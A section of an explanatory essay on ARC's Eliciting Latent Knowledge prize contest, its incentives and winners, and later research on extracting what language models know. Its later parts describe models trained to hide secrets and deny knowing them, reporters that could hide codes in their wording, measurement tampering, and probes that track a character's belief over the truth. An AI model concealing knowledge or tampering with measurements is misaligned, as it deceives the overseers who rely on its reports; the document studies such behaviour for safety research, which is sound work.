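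ARC judged the entries, looked for counterexamples to them and paid the winners, so it had a financial reason to dismiss every counterexample as already known. Nothing suggests that it did so. It paid $250,000 in prizes for proposals that it believed it could break, and admitted making "many fuzzy judgment calls".

Karnofsky's first-round proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible for the money because his seat on ARC's board created a conflict of interest. ARC still named him among the winners and announced the amount.

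### A quarter of a prize for an earlier comment

In a comment on the first-round results, a retroactive winner suggested that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) give 25% of their prize to Scott Viteri, because an earlier comment by Viteri had contributed to the winning idea. The winner estimated that they would have been about half as likely to have the idea without reading Viteri's comment. They suggested the 25% share "based on Shapley value", and believed that ARC had transferred it. The winner appears to be David Dalrymple, since someone thanked "Davidad", his online name, in a reply. Dalrymple's prize was $5,000, so Viteri's share would have been $1,250.

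The Shapley value is a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among people who contributed unequally. *Shapley values*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that no division is mathematically "correct", but that this one has several properties most people would want. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join those who arrived before them, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

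Dalrymple's comment gives only the estimate and the result, but the steps between them are easy to reconstruct. If the idea is worth 1 when both people contribute, Dalrymple's contribution alone is worth ½, because he would have been half as likely to have the idea without Viteri's comment. Viteri's comment alone is worth 0, assuming nobody else would have turned it into the proposal.

| Order of arrival | Dalrymple adds | Viteri adds |
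|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, then Viteri | ½ | ½ |
| Viteri, then Dalrymple | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ¾ | ¼ |

The Shapley calculation always distributes exactly 100% of the prize. Crediting each person with the value that would be lost without them would distribute 150%, because all of the value disappears without Dalrymple and half of it disappears without Viteri.

The same reasoning can apply to a builder and a breaker. Suppose the goal is to learn why a whole class of strategies fails, and neither a proposal nor its counterexample shows this without the other. Each is then worth 0 alone, and the two are worth 1 together, so the builder and the breaker each deserve half. ARC usually supplied the counterexample and had no need to pay itself, so the contest's division of money was less lopsided than it looks. By this reasoning, an outsider who supplied the counterexample also deserved half, but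 the rules didn't recognise that claim.

But the result depends heavily on the estimates. If ARC had a 90% chance of finding the same counterexample itself, the builder and ARC together are worth 0.9 without the outsider, so the outsider's share is much less than half. This may often be the case when the judges are also the most experienced breakers.

### A contest that paid for failures

Later in 2022, researchers working with the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that rewarded entrants for finding failures. Large language models usually improve as developers make them bigger. The researchers sought important tasks on which bigger models did worse, because such tasks might show that training was producing undesirable behaviour.

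The organizers offered up to $250,000, divided into one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. Each entry had to include at least 300 test questions with correct answers and a plot of how four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, performed on them. Entrants didn't have to explain how to fix the failure.

In one winning task, the model had to write a quotation that began with "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" because they had memorized the proverb more thoroughly.

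The announcement of the first round of the *Inverse Scaling Prize* reported 43 submissions and four third prizes. The final announcement reported more than 80 submissions and 11 third prizes by the end of the second round. The organizers awarded no second prizes, and they awarded no grand prize because they hadn't found a robust problem of major long-term importance that would justify one.

Eleven third prizes at the advertised rate come to $55,000, or 22% of the maximum. The original funder, the FTX Future Fund, dropped out after submissions closed, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $49,500 grant to support the contest. The grant may have been $5,500 less than the prize total because people from several institutions connected with the contest could win but not receive money.

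The organizers had much better ways to check a claimed failure than ARC did. They ran the entries on private models that entrants couldn't use while designing their questions, so a task that merely exploited quirks of GPT-3 would probably fail. Contractors checked the answers. A panel of anonymous reviewers then scored each task on six criteria, including importance, novelty and whether the failure recurred when someone rebuilt the task from its description. Organizers could serve on the panel, but reviewers couldn't enter the contest.

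Even so, the contest had paid for real failures in the models of 2022 that might not matter in their successors. Google researchers tested the four first-round winners on larger models and found that performance on two of them eventually recovered. In the organizers' explanation of such cases, a small model asked to complete "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog" or "pigeon" chooses at random. A larger model links beagles to dogs but fails to account for the "not", so it picks "dog" with high confidence. A still larger one may handle the "not" correctly and pick "pigeon".

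### ARC's own prizes for giving up

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a second contest that offered builders and breakers the same amount. *Prizes for matrix completion problems* posed two mathematical questions from ARC's research and promised $5,000 for settling either one. An entrant could settle a question by supplying a fast algorithm or by proving, under a hardness assumption from the literature, that none exists. ARC also offered smaller prizes for anything that helped it in "realizing we should give up".

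Both problems concern positive semidefinite matrices. A symmetric matrix *M* is positive semidefinite if

vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector *v*.

The first problem is to determine whether an *n*-by-*n* matrix with only *m* known entries, including the diagonal, can be filled in to make it positive semidefinite. The second is to find a positive semidefinite matrix that matches *m* given entries of *AA*ᵀ, where the matrix *A* is also given. ARC wanted each problem solved in about *n* × *m* steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 10,000, that is about 10 million steps, compared with roughly a billion for ordinary elimination on a full matrix.

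Readers soon found a fault in the first question. ARC had originally left some diagonal entries unknown, and said in the comments on *Prizes for matrix completion problems* that one could delete the corresponding rows and columns without changing the answer. A reader replied with this matrix:

| ? | 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |

Deleting the first row and column leaves a single 0, which is positive semidefinite. But the original matrix has determinant −1 whatever number replaces the question mark, so no completion is positive semidefinite. ARC agreed and changed the problem to assume that the diagonal was known.

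Another commenter wrote that the first problem was very likely NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm could solve it in a reasonable time for large matrices unless a widely held conjecture is false. Showing this would have won $5,000. The commenter then reread the proof they had cited, saw that it applied only to a restricted kind of completion, and withdrew the claim. Claimed counterexamples in the ELK contest were rarely resolved this clearly, because there was no proof to check for mistakes.

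A third comment, by Jacob Stavrianos with Som Bagchi, argued that ARC was asking for too much precision. ARC would accept a matrix whose eigenvalues fell below zero by no more than a small ε, and wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Reducing ε from a thousandth to a millionth would then double that factor, whereas it would multiply a running time proportional to 1/ε by 1,000. Stavrianos and Bagchi considered the related problem of finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that is mostly zeros. The standard methods either took too many steps as ε shrank or required multiplying full matrices, which was too slow. They stressed that this suggested ARC's goal was difficult but didn't prove it.

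The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results*, published in December 2023, reported no complete solution. ARC had paid $1,500 of a possible $10,000 in main prizes. Elad Hazan won $500 for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a useful paper, and Shalev Ben-David won $500 for reducing the question to the calculation of a known mathematical quantity. ARC awarded the other $500 for an analysis.

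The Alignment Research Center had learned that it probably hadn't overlooked a simple solution, and it decided to relax the mathematical property it had been hoping for. Christiano guessed that an algorithm with a polynomial dependence on 1/ε was possible but challenging. Less than three weeks later, after the contest had closed, Angell (2024) presented solutions of that weaker kind in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*.

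### Would a bounty on counterexamples have worked?

ARC could have added a similar clause to the ELK contest and paid outsiders to break one another's proposals. The worst-case standard would have made this laborious to administer. A breaker needs only a plausible story, and inventing one takes far less work than designing a training strategy. ARC would have had to judge whether each story was plausible, on top of evaluating 197 proposals.

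Many of the counterexamples would also have been the same. ARC used one counterexample, in which the reporter hides a code in facts that the video leaves open, to answer the whole group of 16 prize-winning individuals and teams. At $1,000 for each broken entry, one person with that idea could have claimed $16,000. If ARC had paid everyone who found it, it might have paid for the same idea dozens of times.

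Software security contests have faced this problem too. Code4rena, which runs competitions to find vulnerabilities in computer code, set aside part of the prize money for the best automated tools instead of "awarding 100 people for identifying the same issue", according to its *Historical info*. Human auditors could then concentrate on what the tools missed. ARC's list of known counterexamples had a similar effect on builders, because a proposal defeated by a counterexample on the list could earn at most a $1,000 honourable mention. A bounty for breakers could also have used the list, by paying only the first person to add each counterexample.

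Paying builders has its own drawbacks. An entrant could look for the easiest change that forced ARC to assume something new, even if the change made the proposal no more likely to work. ARC could discourage this by paying the minimum for a narrow repair and more for an idea it found promising. The rules also gave entrants a reason to keep their ideas private until submission, because once a counterexample was published, everyone's later proposals had to address it.

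The greater weakness was that nobody had a financial incentive to test ARC's counterexamples. In the full game, the builder can challenge the breaker's story before the players reject a strategy. In the contest, some of these challenges came only after ARC had decided the awards. Christiano conceded that he might have misunderstood the entry that ran the reporter backwards, but by then ARC had given it only an honourable mention and announced that it didn't have time to correct mistakes. The entrant had won a prize for another proposal, so the money at stake may have been small. ARC could have caught this kind of error by sending each finalist its counterexample and waiting for a reply before it set the prize. This would have been easier than using an outside panel, which would have faced the same fuzzy questions about plausibility.

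## Whether the contest brought new researchers into the field

ARC hoped the contest would teach people about ELK and show them how ARC thinks. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it called working on the worst-case problem a good way to "get into ARC's headspace" and promised to try to answer every clarifying question, however "dumb".

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also advertised in *ARC is hiring!* for one or two researchers to join Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. Applicants needed no research background. ARC most wanted people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that ARC feared good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed.

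ARC could achieve both aims without adding anyone to the field. An entrant may learn a lot from ELK and then return to an unrelated job, and ARC may hire someone who already worked on alignment.

### What entrants put in and got out

Readers of Karnofsky's essay asked how much time they would need. Ajeya Cotra had spent about 100 hours helping to write the ELK report. She estimated that if she had started from the finished report, she would have needed ten hours to come up with a first idea and ten more to turn it into an algorithm with a counterexample. She put her chance of winning $5,000 after that at about 50%, which works out to 40 hours per prize, or $125 an hour. Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education but had often discussed AI safety with Christiano, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that ARC valued at $15,000.

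An ARC staff member suggested that a newcomer with a degree in mathematics or computer science might be a good fit for alignment research if they produced a decent proposal after about ten hours of reading, ten of clearing up confusions and ten of trying out ideas. Failing this test meant little, because good researchers might also fail it. The staff member expected many existing researchers to produce a decent proposal in less than an hour. On these figures, an experienced researcher could earn a prize in a thirtieth of the time a newcomer needed, so the winners would probably include many people already in the field.

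Some newcomers still found the contest encouraging. A software engineer with 15 years' experience, but almost none in machine learning, spent about eight hours reading the report and wrote that they felt for the first time that they might be able to contribute to alignment. A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism took a week off work to try ELK. The report's counterexamples to regularizers did not defeat the manager's proposal, but a very similar counterexample did. The manager thought the first three days had taught them most of what they could learn about being a junior safety researcher, and doubted that the last day or two had been worthwhile.

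One retroactive winner, whom the award encouraged to try harder at ELK, had been on LessWrong for only about a month. An entrant who didn't win a prize in the first round said, in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the winners, that they had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends. They had learned some basics of machine learning but weren't sure what the experience implied about their fitness for the field.

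The contest also put some people off. A machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies in two hours but was uncomfortable submitting them for fear of wasting ARC's time. ARC was worried about people ruling themselves out like this, and its staff replied that they wanted to see the ideas. Another reader found the report's vocabulary overwhelming and asked for a live class. Others suggested online chat groups instead.

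The uncertain closing date was also a problem. At first, ARC planned to judge entries until the end of January but said it might stop earlier. One reader, who could only work on ELK occasionally, became much more hesitant to start because the contest might end before they had submitted anything. ARC later set a fixed deadline.

A participant who entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley later reviewed ELK's effect on the alignment researchers there. People discussed training strategies over lunch and dinner, and some held weekend retreats about ELK. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. The reviewer got most of the benefit from seeing the builder-breaker method in action.

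ARC had more trouble explaining why it worked this way. The reviewer found the worst-case standard strange and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of misalignment. Many people the reviewer met also didn't know whether ELK was the whole alignment problem or only part of it. The reviewer had some sympathy for the view that focusing so much attention on one problem had reduced independent thinking.

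The idea of ELK has outlasted the contest. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visit by someone who had known ARC's approach to AI safety only through ELK.

### What became of the winners

The Alignment Research Center named 32 people in its final results. With Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel, whom those results left out, the total is 34. Twelve of them can be sorted by what they were doing when the contest opened:

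| Position in January 2022 | Winners | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Already worked on AI safety or close to it | Carl Shulman, Victoria Krakovna, Abram Demski, Beth Barnes, Jacob Hilton, Holden Karnofsky | 6 |
| Had already contributed ideas about ELK | Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell, Scott Viteri | 3 |
| Seem to have entered the field at about this time | Sam Marks, Adam Jermyn, Hoagy Cunningham | 3 |
| Not classified | The other winners | 22 |

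The 22 unclassified winners may include many more newcomers, so the table doesn't give the share of winners who were new. Some of the 22 entered with experienced partners. For example, Vikrant Varma worked with Krakovna and Kumar, and Nate Thomas worked with Barnes.

Sam Marks, who won the largest prize, is the most striking case. According to his academic home page, *Samuel Marks*, he studied *p*-adic Hodge theory, a branch of pure mathematics, at Harvard and received his PhD in May 2023. In April 2022, two months after the contest closed, he published a post arguing that anyone very optimistic about ELK should also be optimistic about "outer alignment", the problem of specifying the right training goal. That summer he joined MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. He then became a postdoctoral researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside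 neural networks. According to his MATS page, *Sam Marks*, he now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, whose work includes research on honesty.

Adam Jermyn changed fields just as sharply. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* describes a research fellowship in astrophysics from 2019 to 2022, followed by independent work on AI interpretability and safety. He is now on the technical staff at Anthropic, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD*. But his fellowship ended in the year of the contest, so he may have been looking for new work regardless of the contest.

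Hoagy Cunningham's place in the group is less certain, because the only evidence for it is his later training. He was a MATS fellow and first author on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an interpretability paper with more than 1,000 citations.

### The routes into ARC and MATS

Jacob Hilton, a first-round winner, is the clearest link between the prizes and the staff of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* says that by mid-2023 ARC's permanent theory team consisted of Christiano, Xu and Hilton. A 2025 ARC staff list has Hilton as president and one of five full-time researchers. None of the other four is among the named prize winners.

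But Hilton wasn't new to the field. Before joining ARC, he had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback and on interpretability, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. The contest may have helped him and ARC see whether they suited each other, though ARC doesn't say the contest led to his job.

ARC was hiring so few people that even a very successful contest could have filled only one or two posts. ARC offered full-time researchers $150,000 to $400,000 a year. The $274,000 it spent on the contest was a year's salary near the middle of that range, so a single good hire might have justified the prize money.

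ARC's later recruitment relied on longer trials. In 2023, it offered visiting positions of one to three months and expected about half the visitors to join full-time. It now also recruits through MATS and, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, is looking for fellows who might want to join full-time by September 2027. Unlike a proposal written in ten hours, a trial of this length can show how someone handles a research problem over many weeks.

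MATS grew at the same time as interest in ELK, but there is little sign that it recruited through the contest. MATS's founder, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, had Evan Hubinger mentor the first participants in a six-week work trial. They ended the trial by rewriting and expanding earlier alignment posts in December 2021, before ARC opened the contest.

The second round began in the summer of 2022. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) told applicants to answer questions set by the mentors they hoped to work with. Those accepted spent four weeks reading part-time and two weeks on a research sprint. If the sprint went well, they spent eight more weeks doing research in Berkeley. Participants received $6,000 after the sprint and $16,000 at the end, for a total of $22,000, which was more than ARC's largest prize.

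Prize winners took part in this programme as both fellows and mentors. Marks was a fellow, and Barnes was a mentor that summer. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) also lists Krakovna as a mentor. People could also enter the field through the programme without winning a prize. Megan Kinniment, who isn't among the named winners, was in the same cohort as Marks and went on to work on ARC's evaluations project, according to MATS's *Megan Kinniment*.

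### What might have happened without the contest

The contest may have drawn Marks, a mathematician, into alignment, but the order of events in his career fits just as well with his having entered because he was already becoming interested in AI safety. ARC also chose winners for their ability to solve the kind of problems alignment researchers work on, so they would have been more likely than most people to get research jobs even without the prize money.

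Jobs were also becoming easier to find. MATS's profile of another fellow, *Wes Gurnee*, records that the program grew from 31 fellows in summer 2022 to 58 the following winter. Anthropic (2024) reported that its interpretability team had hired ten people during 2023 and had grown to 17. Many people joined the field in these years, and some would have entered ARC's contest on the way.

The winners are also a small share of the people the contest could have influenced. In the first round, 25 people submitted 30 proposals. If later entrants submitted at the same rate, the 197 proposals came from about 164 people, roughly 130 of whom aren't among the 34 named winners. Some of those may have become researchers, and others may have decided that alignment wasn't for them.

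The strongest testimony that ELK changed a career concerns someone who isn't on the list of winners. The Berkeley reviewer had invited a friend from a student group to come and work on ELK together. The friend came, met the local researchers, moved to Berkeley to train and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer's best guess was that ELK had greatly sped this up. This is one person's judgment about a friend, but unlike a list of jobs, it is evidence about what would have happened without ELK.

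ARC could have collected better evidence by following the people just above and just below its bar. The 24 honourable mentions would make a natural comparison group for entrants who won the minimum prize, since the two groups were probably similar in ability. Even so, the numbers are small. Suppose, to invent a result, that 12 of 24 minimum-prize winners became alignment researchers and 8 of 24 honourable mentions did. The difference is 17 percentage points, but its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is

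√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 24) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points. A gap of this size could easily be luck.

The comparison would also measure only the effect of winning. Everyone in both groups had read the report and attempted the problem, so the comparison would miss anyone who changed careers because of the attempt. To find those people, ARC would have had to ask all entrants what they had planned to do before they heard of the contest.

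### The AI Alignment Prize

Christiano had helped run an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. It rewarded alignment work in four rounds between 2017 and 2019 and did not restrict entrants to a single problem. In *From Announcement*, the three organizers called the first round a success and raised its prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000 because the entries had exceeded their hopes.

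Interest then fell, according to the record of the prize on LessWrong:

| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Second | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

LessWrong gives the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000. The fourth round offered the most money and attracted the fewest entries, so larger prizes alone didn't bring people back. According to LessWrong, the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took to organize limited its success.

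An observer who worked on LessWrong looked at 16 of the awards and couldn't find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment. The winners either worked on alignment already or had financial support that let them concentrate on it for the contest. The observer hadn't entered, because they expected to need about a month of work to have a chance.

One winner replied that he didn't fit this description. During the third round he was taking courses and doing research on the computational design of molecules. He had the central idea for his entry within an hour and developed the entry in his spare time over a few months, working perhaps five to ten hours a week. But he developed the idea for an application to an AI safety research group, so he too was already trying to enter the field.

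The discussion turned from rewarding the best work to supporting beginners. The observer suggested smaller payments for good attempts that didn't succeed. Another participant concluded that beginners need gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes prize, and proposed a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. ARC provided some smaller rewards through its $1,000 honourable mentions, but about 72% of the ELK proposals earned nothing. MATS was closer to the proposed subsidy because its fellows had mentors and received their first payment after six weeks.

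ARC attracted almost twice as many entries in one contest as the AI Alignment Prize did in four rounds. ARC also offered far more money, set a much narrower task, gave worked examples and promised feedback, and any of these might explain the difference. Entries to the earlier prize fell by two thirds in its third round, after two promising rounds. ARC never ran a second ELK contest to test whether its entrants would return.

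## Counterexamples on paper compared with experiments on models

In 2021, many machine learning researchers told ARC that they distrusted theoretical work on alignment because they thought it had poor feedback loops and only a loose connection to real risks. Christiano and colleagues shared many of these concerns, and expected many of the questions in alignment theory to turn out to be badly framed or unhelpful. But they believed that the builder-breaker game provided enough feedback, because players could always try to make an idea more precise and would learn something if they failed.

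### ARC's case for working on paper

Christiano and colleagues claimed that looking for counterexamples on paper had three advantages over running experiments. They could work through many strategies on paper while an experimenter was still implementing one. Their demanding goal narrowed the search, since they could drop a strategy as soon as they found one plausible case in which it failed. They could also study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show.

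The narrower search can succeed only if a worst-case solution exists, which Christiano thought about as likely as not. The argument about weak models was partly about timing. ARC feared that by the time models were strong enough to make such experiments straightforward, the world might urgently need the answer. It wanted strategies ready in case experiments showed that existing methods were failing. It also expected to need experiments itself once it had a strategy that survived the simple test cases.

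### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued for experiments in a discussion of Demski's essay on the game. Turner mainly complained that players keep treating speculative dangers as given. The breaker raises a possible failure, the builder designs around it, and after several rounds they are exploring a tiny, contorted set of the possible solutions and may have lost touch with the real problem.

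Turner's example was an agent that learns to approach diamonds. Developers first train a network on ordinary data, then reward it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. The breaker warns that the agent may learn to model the feedback process and manipulate it. Players often conclude that simple training with rewards won't work, and start designing something complicated. Turner would rather ask what makes a network model its feedback process. He conjectured that a network trained only on ordinary data wouldn't yet do this in detail. If the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, the agent might get the later rewards by acting on that concept too, and might never learn to manipulate the process.

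Turner suggested studying this directly by using interpretability tools to find the concepts that influence the network's decisions, then observing which of those concepts the rewards connect to its behaviour.

Demski replied that the game already allows such work. If the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. A counterexample lowers the estimated value of one branch of a search, and players can return to that branch if the others look worse. Turner agreed that this would be productive and said that the complaint was about the game as he remembered people playing it.

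Demski and Turner still disagreed about how much a test could show. Demski admitted a bias against experiments, because he didn't see how to generalise with confidence from present models to far more capable ones. He compared it to judging the land beyond the next hill by checking only this side. He thought some random part of a large enough network might already implement the unwanted goal, so training would have to distinguish that goal from the wanted one. Turner expected training to favour simpler patterns. Demski answered that a measure of simplicity known to exclude models of the training process would basically solve the problem of AI systems that hide their goals, but nobody had managed to make the argument work. ARC had a similar difficulty when it tried to penalise complexity, because the human simulator can be the simpler reporter.

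Demski's reply suits his own version of the game, in which a builder may argue that a plan will probably work. In that version, a test showing that networks rarely model their feedback would help the builder. It would help much less under ARC's worst-case standard, which counts even a rare failure against the plan. The builder would then need an experiment showing that the breaker's story is impossible, and few experiments can do that. Turner's complaint is therefore stronger against ARC's game than against Demski's.

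### A search for consistent answers

A year after ARC posed ELK, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what language models know, without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They thought few features inside a model other than truth would behave this way.

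CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two texts, one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no". It records the model's activations for each text and subtracts the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the word "yes" or "no" itself matters less. It then trains a probe, a simple function that converts activations into the probability that a text is true. The probe minimises

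[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 50% to everything, so the right-hand term rewards confidence. If the probe gives "yes" 90% and "no" 20%, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 50%, the loss is 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. They compared it with the model's own answers, which they adjusted so that it chose each option equally often, and with a probe that had access to the correct labels. One of their six models, T0, had already trained on nine of the datasets, so they left it out of the average:

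| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain of four points owes a lot to T5. Without T5 it would be about two points.

In a second test, closer to ELK, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each new one to try to get the model to imitate the mistakes even if it had the knowledge to answer correctly. Most of the models did not do this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence, though from only one model, that a probe can recover a right answer when the model's output is wrong.

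The researchers could score the probe because people could answer all the questions, so a probe that had learned what a well-informed person would say could have done just as well as one that had learned to extract the model's latent knowledge.

### A breaker with a proof and an experiment

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, criticized CCS in two ways. They first proved that its loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is always confident, so both terms of the loss are zero. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be converted into one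 that tracks an arbitrary property and has the same loss.

The theorems use the breaker's move from ARC's game, which is to present a bad reporter that does as well in training as the good one. They have the same limitation, because they show that bad probes exist but not that training finds them, or even that a simple probe can be bad in this way.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what training finds in practice. They took film reviews, added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and ran CCS and two standard methods of finding patterns in unlabelled data on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them cut accuracy on whether a review was positive to 50%, no better than chance. The two standard methods mostly detected the random word instead. CCS gave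 mixed results across 50 random starting points, but many of its probes identified the word perfectly.

No real dataset would contain such an odd distraction, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This closely resembles the human simulator, since the probe gives what somebody in the text believes. A defender of CCS could reply that the prompt practically tells the model to agree with Alice. But a probe for knowledge is supposed to ignore such pressure, and Burns and colleagues had reported that CCS could resist a misleading prompt.

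A subtler version described Alice's general attitude without stating her verdict on each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion and the rest did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. With an instruction-tuned model, which has extra training to follow requests, Alice had to repeat her view several times before the effect became as clear.

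Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature is sometimes knowledge, which would explain the good results on ordinary prompts. They expect more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character believes, but their experiments don't establish this.

The paper consists almost entirely of counterexamples and, unlike ARC's contest results, carries its authors' names. Two of them had also been on the builders' side of ARC's game: Vikrant Varma, one of three equal first authors, had shared an ELK prize as a builder, and Rohin Shah, the last author, had sent ARC ideas before the contest. The paper also credits earlier critics, including one who had noticed that a standard statistical method was 97–98% as effective as CCS. Breakers thus earned ordinary academic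 credit without needing a prize. Like ARC's list, the paper gives later builders tests to meet, in this case sanity checks for new methods.

### Models with something to hide

Researchers can score a probe for hidden knowledge more easily if they put the knowledge in the model themselves. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models, which make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appears in the prompt and otherwise answer normally. Researchers can then train a probe on the normal prompts and test it on the ones with Bob. In the same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for measurement tampering that resembles a text version of the SmartVault. Each example has several measurements of whether something happened, and the task is to separate real events from cases in which tampering made every measurement positive.

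Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact and deny knowing it. One hints at a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but refuses to reveal the instruction. The third has learned the user's gender and gives advice to match, but claims not to know it. Samuel Marks, who won the largest prize in ARC's contest, was one of the project's two main advisers.

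A smaller model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret. The most effective techniques needed no access to the activations of the model keeping the secret. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of that model's reply, "My secret is:", and let it continue. In another, they had it write the user's next message, on the theory that it had learned secrecy only for its own replies. Both techniques had success rates above 90% for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Both did much worse on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, though asking for it in another language helped.

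Interpretability tools also helped the auditor, but less. When someone asks for the secret directly, a model can refuse without retrieving it, so the secret may not appear in its activations. In an earlier draft, these tools had seemed much better at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to the training data, which contained so little besides the secret that the model's activations were always biased towards it. They mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation and reported the correction.

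Unlike ARC's bad reporters, these models have learned to withhold an answer they could easily put into words, and a developer can often get it out by writing the right opening for their answer. A human simulator isn't withholding anything, so if a developer started its answer with "The truth is:", it would continue with what a person would believe.

Lie-detection probes depend on human labels, which is a more familiar weakness. Researchers train them on labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this approach to strategic deception in 2025. Labels help where they exist, as the right-hand column of the CCS results shows. But if people can label only the lies they recognise, the probe has to generalise to the ones they don't. ARC hoped for the same kind of generalisation in its baseline strategy.

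Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which nobody had specially trained to keep a secret. The model answered 129 two-choice questions perfectly, but when each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The researchers found that features for detecting harm were interacting with a refusal feature and drawing the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. They presented this as preliminary work, but it shows that researchers can use experiments to find out why a model gives a wrong answer, while a breaker working on paper can only suppose a reason.

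### Turning activations into text

The most common idea among ARC's prize winners was a reporter whose answers help another AI. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built something very similar at Anthropic. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for

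1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations),

which is 0 for a guess that always gives the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The pair began at about 0.3 to 0.4, after practice on summaries of text, and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

ARC's breaker had objected that such a reporter could hide a code in its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward requires the descriptions to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In practice, early training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from normal text kept the descriptions readable, and they became more informative as training went on. ARC's counterexample still stands, since it concerns what could happen, but the result shows that a strategy can be useful even if it fails in the worst case.

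The method also needs no labels. Researchers trained earlier systems of this kind, including the activation oracles that resemble ARC's reporter, on questions whose answers they already knew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such systems must generalise from a narrow set of examples.

The researchers tested the descriptions by changing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a carrot, the description suggested that it already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. It then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a more practical case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had inferred the user was really a Russian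 speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

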